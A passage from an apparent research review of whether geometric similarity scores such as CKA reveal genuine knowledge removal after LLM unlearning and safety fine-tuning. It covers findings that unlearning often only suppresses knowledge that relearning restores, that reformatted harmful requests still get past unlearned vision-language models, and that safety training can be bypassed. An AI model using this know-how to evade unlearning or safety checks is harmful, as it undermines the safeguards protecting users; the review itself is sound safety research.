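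Some of the change in representations may not be needed for forgetting. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) uses the term "recoverable drift" for changes that a developer can undo without bringing back the forgotten knowledge. Its method first edits the model to forget, then trains it to match the original on everything else while holding the forgetting fixed. A researcher could compute CKA after the second step. Any difference that remained on the forget set would be more likely to reflect targeted change, although the knowledge still might not have been removed.

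### What PCA distance adds

Xu and colleagues use four tools, including CKA. For several unlearning methods, they report another of the four, the mean PCA distance. To calculate it, they find the first two principal components of the original model's activations at each layer, project the average activation onto them before and after unlearning, and measure the distance between the two projections. They then average this distance over all layers.

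PCA distance detects a shift common to the whole forget set, which linear CKA and Procrustes distance do not. It does not detect changes in which points move relative to one another while their average stays the same. PCA distance is a useful complement to CKA, but a large PCA distance is not evidence that CKA would have been low.

Real unlearning seems to include this kind of shift shared across examples. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the distance between the average activations of a fine-tuned model and its unlearned copy was about the same at every layer for most languages. The differences specific to individual examples grew with depth.

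That study also compared the unlearned model with the base model, which had never learned the target facts. The unlearned model was about as far from the base as the fine-tuned model was, so unlearning had not simply reversed the fine-tuning. This alone doesn't show that the facts survived, because a model that had learned everything in the fine-tuning data except those facts would presumably also be some distance from the base.

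PCA distance also has drawbacks, because it ignores movement in all but two directions and depends on the scale of a model's activations. Qwen3-14B showed hardly any forgetting at a distance of 25.9, with forget-set accuracy still at 75.2%, whereas Yi-6B collapsed almost completely at a distance of 11.5.

Even within one model, a larger distance doesn't always mean more resistance to relearning. Negative preference optimization at its highest learning rate moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.3 on the forget set, and relearning restored forget-set accuracy to 43.6%. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ moved the same model by 2.6, but relearning restored accuracy to 77.2%.

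### RMU, which alters representations directly

The methods so far work on the model's outputs, and any change to its hidden layers is a side effect. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on the hidden layers directly. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as picking a random direction, scaling it to a chosen length and pushing the model's activations on the forget set towards the resulting vector. A second loss term keeps activations on the retain set close to the original model's. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the intended effect is that activations for two different people reach the same point, so the later layers receive identical input and must produce the same output for both.

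Linear CKA and Procrustes distance can miss the change RMU makes when it moves forget-set activations only part of the way to the target. Suppose it moves every one of them 90% of the way. The points keep the same arrangement at a tenth of the size, so on the forget set alone linear CKA is exactly 1 and Procrustes distance is exactly 0. If all the activations reached the target, they would be identical and neither measure would be defined.

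Xu and colleagues evaluate RMU with accuracy and PCA distance, but not CKA. The next table compares those results with results for gradient ascent and a method called WAGLE. The last column divides PCA distance on the forget set by PCA distance on the retain set, so a higher number means the change was more specific to the forget set.

| Method and learning rate | Relearning data | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned (%) | Forget-set accuracy, relearned (%) | Retain-set accuracy, unlearned (%) | PCA distance, forget set | PCA distance, retain set | Ratio |
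|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Forget set | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forget set | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 121.5 | 1.1 |
| RMU, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Forget set | 22.1 | 78.5 | 38.5 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| RMU, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forget set | 2.3 | 45.5 | 5.1 | 40.3 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| WAGLE, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Retain set | 37.8 | 46.9 | 55.9 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
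| WAGLE, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Unrelated text | 27.8 | 31.5 | 51.4 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 3.1 |

Gradient ascent at the higher rate moved the representations of the two sets almost equally. The difference between 133.2 and 121.5 is small compared with the variation among the four random seeds. RMU at 5 × 10⁻⁶ was much more selective and moved the forget set's representations nearly three times as far as the retain set's. But relearning restored forget-set accuracy to 78.5%, almost the original level. So even a method that acts directly on the representations can make a change that is specific to the targeted content but only suppresses it.

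At 3 × 10⁻⁵, RMU lost most of its selectivity and removed nearly all of the model's accuracy on both sets. Relearning brought forget-set accuracy back to 45.5%, but PCA distance fell only from 40.3 to 33.4, so much of the performance returned without the average activations returning to their original positions. Relearning can evidently restore the same answers through different internal computations, which is another reason not to treat distance from the original model as a measure of what was lost.

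### The WAGLE runs

WAGLE restricts unlearning to the weights that most influence the forget set. Xu and colleagues combined it with gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set, and after 50 unlearning requests this combination came closest to targeted, permanent forgetting in their experiments. At a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, which is a serious loss but not a collapse. They saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

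The movement was also selective, with a ratio of 3.1, and relearning barely reduced it. These runs would be the best available case for the strong reading if CKA had fallen on the forget set and stayed high on the retain set. However, the evidence reported for them is PCA distance, which can't substitute for CKA.

Unrelated text is a weak test of whether the information is gone. With plain gradient ascent at 6 × 10⁻⁶, the amount and source of the relearning data made an enormous difference:

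| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Accuracy after relearning on the forget set (%) | On the retain set (%) | On unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on a tenth of the forget set reversed most of this forgetting, which would have looked irreversible in a test that used only a little unrelated text. The WAGLE models needed the same harder test, but the study doesn't report relearning on the forget set for them. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible".

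WAGLE still did better than gradient ascent in a comparable test. The gradient ascent model regained 39 points of accuracy with unrelated text equal to 60% of its forget set, while the WAGLE model regained fewer than four with an amount equal to its own, smaller forget set. Gradient ascent was therefore the more reversible of the two methods, even though it had moved the forget set's representations further (31.7 compared with 26.0).

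A larger comparison of models suggests that CKA is poor at distinguishing models that have the target knowledge from models that don't. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, tests metrics on a pool of each kind. A metric's score is the probability that it correctly ranks two models, one drawn at random from each pool, so random guessing scores 0.5. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), CKA scored 0.648 on this kind of test, compared with 0.971 for a method that intervenes on activations.

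Geometric measures may work better when they target one concept. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) takes a model's activations on a question about a concept such as Harry Potter, subtracts its activations on the same question with the identifying details removed, and tests whether the resulting difference vectors point the same way across many questions. In all ten models tested, the vectors agreed more for Harry Potter than for authors invented for a benchmark. The subtraction cancels much of the ordinary language processing that dominates a CKA score. However, the method can't fully distinguish unlearning from general damage, because a broken model could also produce scattered vectors. The relation between scatter and knowledge recovery after unlearning also depended on the method of attack.

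### Text unlearning that carried over to images

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used CKA in a different design. They studied whether unlearning in one medium affects the other in three vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. In one experiment, they trained the models on 1,500 harmful text prompts to make harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while preserving behaviour on ordinary prompts. They then gave the models pictures of written harmful requests.

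In LLaVA-1.5, one of the three, the share of replies to these pictures that contained no refusal phrase fell from 86% to 1%. That count includes many harmless replies, such as gibberish and "I don't know". A safety classifier flagged 33.8% of the replies as unsafe before unlearning and 0.4% after. By both measures, the text training almost completely changed how the model answered pictures. Yet CKA between the original and unlearned models on harmful pictures was 0.95.

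Balaji and colleagues computed CKA from only 100 inputs of each type, but they used the debiased version, so the small sample alone does not explain the high score. In five of their six combinations of model and training medium, lower CKA in the other medium went with stronger transfer. The exception was LLaVA's text unlearning. They infer that text and images share a decision boundary at LLaVA's output layer. Unlearning would then move this boundary and make the model refuse, while barely changing how it represents images.

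That explanation is doubtful if it means that the output weights changed, because the team trained only small adapters attached to the language model's attention layers and froze everything else. With the output weights fixed, the model can give a different answer only if its final hidden vectors are different. Something in the hidden layers must therefore have changed, and CKA registered little of it.

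Unlearning may have moved the representations of all the harmful pictures in the same direction, towards refusal. CKA would have missed such a shift, as in the earlier example of the shifted harmful prompts, because Balaji and colleagues scored harmful text, harmful pictures, safe text and safe pictures separately. Alternatively, unlearning may have needed only a small change, in which case the score of 0.95 is accurate.

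The team also tested the unlearned models on 90 new pictures that presented harmful requests as role-play, in altered spelling and in nine other styles. LLaVA gave no refusal phrase in 69.2% of its replies, and the classifier flagged 16.3% as unsafe. The classifier probably missed many unsafe replies, since in a separate check of unlearned models it missed about three quarters of the replies that human judges called unsafe. So people could still get harmful replies by changing the format of a request.

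In InstructBLIP, CKA fell earlier and further than in the other two models, starting around layer 20. On the strong reading, its unlearning should have been the most thorough. It refused somewhat more often than LLaVA on the new pictures, with 57.7% of its replies lacking a refusal phrase, but the classifier flagged slightly more of its replies (19.2%). The larger change in its representations therefore brought no clear gain in safety. There are no scores on these pictures from before unlearning for either model, so the figures show what behaviour was still possible afterwards, but not how much had returned.

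### The missing Procrustes results

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Balaji and colleagues used Procrustes distance. Four searches of arXiv found no study of unlearning in language models that reports it.

Procrustes distance might have added information in the runs where CKA stayed near 1. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a high enough CKA forces the Procrustes error to be low, but how high it must be depends on how the variance is spread. In the earlier example with half of the variance spread over 100 weak directions, CKA was 0.99 and Procrustes distance was 1.0. CKA could therefore stay near 1 despite a substantial change in weaker directions, where knowledge of a narrow topic might well lie.

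Procrustes distance would be less useful for distinguishing removal from damage, because it would presumably also be large for the models that gradient ascent destroyed. The version without rescaling would at least detect RMU shrinking the forget set's activations towards one point. Researchers can compute both versions from the activations they already record for CKA.

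## Safety fine-tuning

Retained knowledge counts against an unlearning method but usually not against safety fine-tuning, because a model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it. It is more useful to ask whether safety fine-tuning changes how the model represents harmful requests or only how it answers them.

If the output weights don't change, the representations near the output must differ in either case. The important questions are how early in the network the difference begins and whether it is larger for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones.

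### What ordinary fine-tuning does

The first CKA studies of fine-tuned transformers used small models that classify text. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) covers three such models, fine-tuned on twelve language tasks. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed close to the original model, while the later layers no longer resembled any of the original layers. Two copies of ALBERT fine-tuned on the same task from different random restarts had similar later layers, so the task explained much of the change. The third model, ELECTRA, did not show the same clear split between early and late layers.

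A layer's representations can change a lot even if the layer contributes little to the model's behavior. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so a change made halfway through the network is still present in every later layer. When Phang and colleagues discarded the top four layers of a RoBERTa fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, its score fell from 96.1 to 95.5.

Later layers also change most when training starts from random weights. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (Goerttler and Obermayer, 2022) found this in small image networks and warned against interpreting small changes in early layers without a comparison. Fine-tuning pretrained networks on random labels changed the representations more than fine-tuning on meaningful labels did, and left them closer to the network's random starting point than to its pretrained state. The amount of change therefore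 depends partly on how much of the existing structure the new task can use, and safety fine-tuning can presumably use most of it.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested the pattern on a much larger scale, using both linear CKA and Procrustes distance on 240 fine-tuning runs across 15 language models. Layers nearer the output changed more in 189 of 190 standard runs, and both measures showed the same direction of trend every time.

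Later layers usually receive larger weight updates, which could explain the trend by itself. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights moved by the same fraction of their size. With ordinary next-word training, rescaling did not remove the trend in GPT-2, where the slope of Procrustes distance against depth rose from 0.51 to 0.61. The slope fell from 0.13 to zero in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but it was 0.27 with rescaling in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. Larger updates therefore explain only part of the trend, and how much they explain varies between models.

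The final layer accounted for 98% of the total CKA change in GPT-2 and 47% in Pythia. Billa attributes the difference to architecture, but the pooling method may also contribute. Each input's row was the average of its activations over all tokens, so a very large first-token activation could have kept CKA near 1 in the middle layers.

None of these runs used instruction tuning or learning from human preferences. Still, if nearly every kind of fine-tuning changes the last layers most, finding the same pattern in a safety-tuned model gives almost no information about safety.

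### Drift on harmful and ordinary prompts

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, addressed this problem by comparing two kinds of prompt at every layer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which already had safety training, on 10,000 worked examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Although the examples contained nothing harmful, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

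The team computed linear CKA between each model's activations before and after this training, using 300 harmful prompts and 300 ordinary instructions. For each layer they then calculated

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on ordinary instructions)

The numerator and denominator measure how far each set of representations drifted from its original arrangement. A ratio of 1 means both sets drifted equally, and a ratio of 2 means the representations of harmful prompts drifted twice as much. The table shows selected layers, counted from 0.

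| Model and layer | Drift, harmful prompts | Drift, ordinary instructions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 13 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.95 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 26 | 0.225 | 0.156 | 1.45 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.263 | 0.377 | 0.70 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.326 | 0.424 | 0.77 |

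In the 3B model, raw drift on harmful prompts was three times as large in the last layer as in layer 23. But drift on ordinary instructions was almost as large there, so most of that change had nothing to do with harmfulness. The ratio of drift on harmful prompts to drift on ordinary instructions was highest in layers 20 to 26, at 1.45 to 2.27. In the 7B model, the ratio peaked at only 1.25 to 1.50, in layers 15 to 19, and ordinary instructions drifted more than harmful prompts in the last seven layers.

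A ratio becomes unstable when its numerator and denominator are both small. In layers 2 to 11 of the 3B model, the ratio ranged from 1.20 to 2.21, but Zhu and colleagues dismissed these values as noise because drift on harmful prompts was below 0.035. At layer 6, a difference of only 0.013 produced a ratio above 2. Their explanation is reasonable but not certain, since all ten layers deviate in the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence against noise than ten independent measurements would be, because neighbouring layers share most of their activations.

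Even a high ratio could mean only that the representations of harmful prompts are easier to disturb. Computing the same ratio for a model that kept its refusals after similar training would test this. The same study includes three candidates. Fine-tuning on this kind of data did not make Qwen2.5-14B less safe, and neither Gemma 3 4B nor Ministral 3 3B fulfilled more harmful requests afterward. The loss of safety is therefore far from universal, and the two ratio profiles come from two models in one family.

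Zhu and colleagues also trained two kinds of linear probe. One classified prompts as harmful or ordinary and was about 98% accurate before and after the reasoning training. The other predicted whether the model would refuse a harmful prompt, and after the training was no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones but no longer acted on that distinction.

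The evidence that recognition stayed intact is fairly good, although harmful prompts and ordinary instructions are easy to tell apart because they use different words. The evidence about the decision is weaker. The original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 harmful prompts, so a probe that always predicted refusal would have been right 91% of the time. The decision probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, where it scored 92.3% against 91.7%, so it had little advantage to lose.

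The study measures a loss of safety. Although linear CKA is symmetric, the result doesn't show what safety training changes, because a model that has lost some of its safety through reasoning training is not the same as the model before safety training. Teaching a model to refuse may change different layers. The ratio also doesn't establish which layers cause the unsafe answers, and holding the peak layers steady during training restored safety only in the 7B model.

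### Base models and their safety-tuned versions

The obvious experiment is to use linear CKA or Procrustes distance to compare a model before and after safety training. Two searches for such comparisons found few relevant studies, and the closest used neither measure. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) computes linear CKA layer by layer on harmful prompts, but it compares aligned models with versions whose safety training has been undone, not with versions from before that training.

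Comparing a published base model with its chat version can't isolate the effect of safety training. Developers train the chat version to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and any of these could lower the CKA score between the two. A cleaner test would start from one instruction-tuned model, train some copies on safety data and others on an equal amount of neutral data, and compare the drift ratios of the two groups.

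Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after post-training. The prompts came in matched groups with the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos trained a probe to separate safe from unsafe prompts in a base model, then applied it unchanged to the chat model.

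The probe's performance barely changed in any of four model families. Tsatsos measured it by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, and changed by between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models. The base models therefore already represented something close to harmfulness, and the old probe could still detect it after post-training. This favours the view that chat models mostly respond to harmful requests differently rather than represent them differently. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the probes partly detect alarming language. On another benchmark, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous.

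The representations had still changed. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 34 degrees between the base and chat models. In models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, it rotated by 31 to 35 degrees. For these models, Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The control directions rotated by about as much, so the 31 to 35 degree rotation does not show a change specific to safety.

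### How safety training reshapes harmful prompts

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what safety training adds in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They mainly used small transformers trained on an artificial language, in which a task and its object could be unsafe in combination, such as "design" and "bomb". They repeated some tests on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and their chat versions.

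Activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in deeper layers, and stronger safety training pushed the clusters further apart. The change in weights affected unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones. Activations in the Llama chat models clustered in a similar way.

The unsafe cluster changed shape as well as position after safety training. A single direction then accounted for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe inputs, whose cluster kept roughly the same shape as before.

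Both geometric measures should detect a change like this even on harmful prompts alone. Suppose the representation of these prompts has 100 directions, one of which accounts for 12% of the variance, with the rest spread evenly. If that direction grows until it accounts for 62% and the others stay the same, linear CKA falls to 0.84 and Procrustes distance rises to 0.55. A probe could still recover the same information, because every direction is still there. The scores would correctly show that the geometry had changed, but it would be wrong to infer that the model had lost knowledge.

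The result would depend on which harmful prompts the researcher chose. Jain and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts that got around a model's refusals produced activations similar to those of safe inputs and barely triggered the new transformation. Plainly worded harmful requests could therefore show a large change even if the model processes disguised versions of the same requests much as it did before.

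Two models can also refuse equally well while differing internally. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that went straight into safety training with models that were trained on harmful examples before the same safety training. Both groups ended with attack success rates near zero. When both were given further harmful examples, the previously exposed models became unsafe sooner.

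Yang and colleagues found traces of this history before the further training. They translated activations from the middle and later layers into 20-word lists and counted the words that expressed harmful goals or methods. In the model with 4 billion parameters, where the average gap was largest, previous exposure added about 0.11 such words per list. Such a small difference would probably be hard to detect in a score for a whole layer, even though it accompanied a real difference in how easily the safety training was undone.

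### Changes to the average activation

Safety training can also work by shifting activations in a way that centring hides. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium to prefer non-toxic text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic output, the model's average toxicity score from an automated detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

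Training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter matrix or vector in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, including the vectors that promote toxic words when the model activates them. Many small changes across the layers together moved the activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors. Lee and colleagues call this a bypass, and they restored the toxic behaviour by making the vectors easy to trigger again.

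They also ran a simpler experiment without any preference training. Subtracting one fixed vector from the model's last-layer activations reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245, which is most of the improvement that training achieved. On any fixed input set, centring removes this shift, so linear CKA at that layer is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0. A large change in behaviour can therefore come from an internal change that neither measure can detect, even with perfect data. This experiment does not measure how much of the trained model's own offset was common to all prompts, and any part that varied between prompts would still affect both scores.

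The average shift in activations can carry detailed information about what a model learned. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as believing a set of false facts, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

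They then used the model to translate the average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", although the input text was unrelated to cooking. Adding the difference to the activations during generation also made models write text that resembled their fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and it did over 30 times better on specific details.

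If each text contributes one row, taken from the same token position, linear CKA and Procrustes distance discard this average difference, and therefore all the evidence the agent used to work out what the model had learned.

Safety fine-tuning may leave a fainter trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift in average activations is a form of overfitting to data on a single theme, and mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broad chat training, which usually includes the safety examples. The trace is more likely to be visible after a short safety run on one topic than after broad chat training. Checking for it adds almost no work to a CKA comparison, because centring already requires each model's average activation. As with CKA, interpreting the size of the shift requires a control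 run.

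## Geometric scores compared with probes, recovery tests and interventions

After unlearning, a model can answer wrongly, fail a probe and resist relearning while still holding the information, because each test can be negative for reasons other than removal. A geometric score would be useful if it detected something these tests miss.

### What outputs, probes and relearning can miss

Most output tests check only the finished text, but a model can keep a name out of its answers and still give it a high probability. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, measured both the text and the name's probability while making nine language models forget real people. Their method averages a model's activations on prompts about a person, subtracts an average for random noise, and uses the difference as that person's signature. Small modules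 weaken the activations along the signature's direction while the model runs. Further training then builds the resulting refusals into an adapter, a small set of added weights.

Afterwards, seven of the nine models named the person in at most 5% of their answers, but three of those seven still assigned the name a high probability early in the answer. These three scored 3.06, 6.19 and 11.03 on the team's measure, where anything above 1 counts as hidden knowledge.

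The other four models scored below 0.1. Mahmood and colleagues call this "true erasure", which is too strong a label. Their training directly penalises the model for giving probability to the name, so a low score may show only that this penalty worked. The researchers also ran each model only once and did no relearning tests. Linear CKA would not have shown whether the name was erased, because it barely changes when a single direction is weakened.

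Probes often find information that no longer appears in a model's outputs. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four unlearning recipes meant to stop code models with about 7 billion parameters from using outdated library functions. At every checkpoint, linear probes distinguished outdated from current usage as well as they did in the base model. A small amount of recovery training also brought the outdated usage back, in two model families and for two libraries. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) had earlier probed a Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. On easy questions, the probes identified the right answer as accurately as they did in the original model.

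A probe can also succeed by using information that the model does not use, or that can be inferred from the prompt alone. Outdated and current code are written differently, so the code-model probes may partly have detected differences in the text. Probing a model that had never seen the library would give the right baseline, as probing retrained image classifiers did for forgotten classes. The return of outdated usage after recovery training is better evidence of suppression, provided that the training did not teach it again.

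A failed probe does not show that information was removed, either. The method in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) corrupts the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Linear probes on the output scores fell to chance in all three models tested, but switching off the corruption would restore the original model. CKA would help here, because it would be exactly 1 at every layer if the original model were compared with the unlearned one with the corruption off. Linear probes also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, such as a property that depends on whether two features agree.

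Relearning depends on the budget and the data, as the Yi-6B runs showed. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used eight methods to make it forget 20 of the 100 classes. After one method, influence unlearning, the network still classified all of the forgotten training images correctly. But when they replaced each network's final classifier with one trained only on the retained classes, accuracy on the forgotten images was 0% for every method. A classifier that never sees a label during training is unlikely to predict it, so almost any network would pass this test. The methods differed only when the new classifier was also trained on half of the forgotten images.

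### Restoring features from the original network

Researchers can also intervene on the activations directly. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified features specific to one class and confirmed the choice by deleting those features from the original network. This cut accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

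They then ran each forgotten image through both the original and the unlearned network. In the unlearned network, they pushed the chosen features towards their original values and well beyond, then ran the remaining layers to get a prediction. If the network predicted the forgotten class again, they counted the information as suppressed rather than deleted.

The table gives percent accuracy on the forgotten class, before and after restoring features at layer 10 of a vision transformer. The class was birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

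| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNette, before | ImageNette, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a pretrained network | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy rose above 80% on both datasets for eight of the twelve methods tested, including retraining. Jang and colleagues attribute the retraining result to the starting network, which had already learned to represent birds during pretraining on a much larger image collection. That is plausible, but the test also adds outside information. The original network has already processed the same image, and the restoration step amplifies its difference from the unlearned network tenfold. A high score therefore shows that the later layers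 can still use these features when they are supplied, but not that the unlearned network could have produced them itself.

A score of zero can also be misleading. EU-K normally resets and retrains the last few layers while the earlier ones stay frozen. In a frozen layer, the original and unlearned networks have the same feature values, so there is nothing to restore, and accuracy stays at zero however much that layer encodes about birds. If the layers tested were frozen, EU-K's perfect result is very weak evidence that it removed this information. Linear CKA or Procrustes distance would reveal the problem by showing no change in those layers.

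### Geometry and later training

Dolgova and colleagues also prove a direct link between geometry and relearning. Take an unlearned and a retrained network that give the same outputs on a set of inputs. Each computes its outputs as Wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector for input x and W holds the final classifier's weights. Now train only W, for one step of size η on input i. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, W becomes W − ηφ(xᵢ)gᵀ, and the output for any other input j changes by

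−η ⟨φ(xⱼ), φ(xᵢ)⟩ g

The term in angle brackets is an entry of the table of inner products used to compute linear CKA. Since the networks started with equal outputs, g is the same for both, and any disagreement between their outputs after the step comes from a difference between their tables. If we square the disagreement, divide by η²‖g‖² and add up the results for updates on every input, we get exactly the squared Frobenius distance between the two uncentred tables. Centring cannot increase this distance, so the squared distance between the centred tables is a lower bound on the total.

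Two networks with identical outputs will therefore diverge under further training if their geometry differs. The result covers one training step in the last layer and uses the plain distance between tables, whereas CKA divides out their sizes. It also measures only how far an unlearned network departs from a retrained one, and a departure could mean that the unlearned network recovers the forgotten class more easily or less easily.

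To test the idea over longer training, Dolgova and colleagues built a score from sets of 20 networks with different seeds. They took the strongest principal components of the retrained networks, grouped those that recurred across seeds, and measured how well the unlearned networks reproduced each one. They also ran the comparison in reverse to find features that only the unlearned networks had. For most methods, a larger mismatch on the forgotten classes was associated with a larger difference from the retrained networks after partial relearning. Influence unlearning was an exception and grouped with the original network.

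The researchers then changed the features themselves. On a flower-recognition task, a new classifier reached 90.3% accuracy on the retrained network's features and 80.4% on SalUn's. Adding the missing features closed most of this gap, while adding random ones did not. In the relearning test, swapping SalUn's extra features for the missing ones brought its behaviour closer to the retrained network's, although swapping in random features as a control also helped somewhat. This is good evidence that some geometric differences affect what a network does later.

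This evidence supports CKA less strongly, because CKA gives a single number that doesn't distinguish losing a feature from gaining one. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data causes the retrained network to learn a feature the original never had, so some distance from the original can be correct. They also found that CKA with a single retrained network is an unreliable target. Among their vision transformers, separately retrained networks were more similar to the retrained reference than any unlearned network. But retrained ResNet-56 networks differed so much from one another that networks unlearned with AMUN matched the reference as well as they did, or slightly better.

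Geometry predicts recovery less well in language models. Across about 45 unlearned models, Peleg and colleagues found that those with more scattered concept vectors tended to recover less knowledge when the prompt included helpful examples (rank correlation −0.51). A correlation of that size is too weak to certify any one model.

### The layers that change and the layers that matter

Computing CKA layer by layer shows where the activations changed most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether those layers are also the ones responsible for what the model learned in training. They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to classify sentiment, answer questions and translate, using two datasets for each task.

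The connections that matter for a task were identified by masking the key words in each input and estimating how much the output would change if a single connection carried its value from the masked version. As a check, actually swapping in the masked values for the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

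The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers for every model and task. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

This conclusion should probably hold for unlearning too, although none of the tasks involved safety. A component that already worked before fine-tuning can be essential without changing, so the method shows which parts of the fine-tuned model matter but not which changes do. A more direct test for unlearning is to restore the original model's activations at one layer and see whether the old answer returns. The activation-patching method that did much better than CKA on language models is a test of this kind.

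Model stitching, another form of intervention, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then tests whether the combined network works. If an unlearned model's early layers still produced the forgotten answers when joined to the original's later layers, those early layers would still contain the information in a usable form. The joining layer can also undo the uneven stretching that distorts CKA scores.

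Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, show that ordinary stitching can overstate how similar two networks are. They trained an image network on pictures in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. On pictures without the pixel, the network did barely better than chance, yet it still appeared highly similar in the deep layers when stitched to a normally trained network. They then generated artificial inputs that the first network represents almost exactly as it represents the real images, and trained the joining layer on those. Agreement between the two networks quickly fell to chance.

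On ordinary images, CKA similarly missed differences that appeared with the generated inputs. Even with those inputs, it could differ considerably from the stitching result. These experiments cover only image classifiers. Another risk for unlearning is that a joining layer trained on the forgotten examples might learn the answers itself. Stitching a model that never learned those answers to the same later layers would show how much this affects the result.

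### Four outcomes

Combining a geometric score with a recovery test gives four possible outcomes. In the table, similarity to the original model is high if it falls within the range of suitable control runs and low if it falls below that range.

| Similarity | Does the information return? | Example | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
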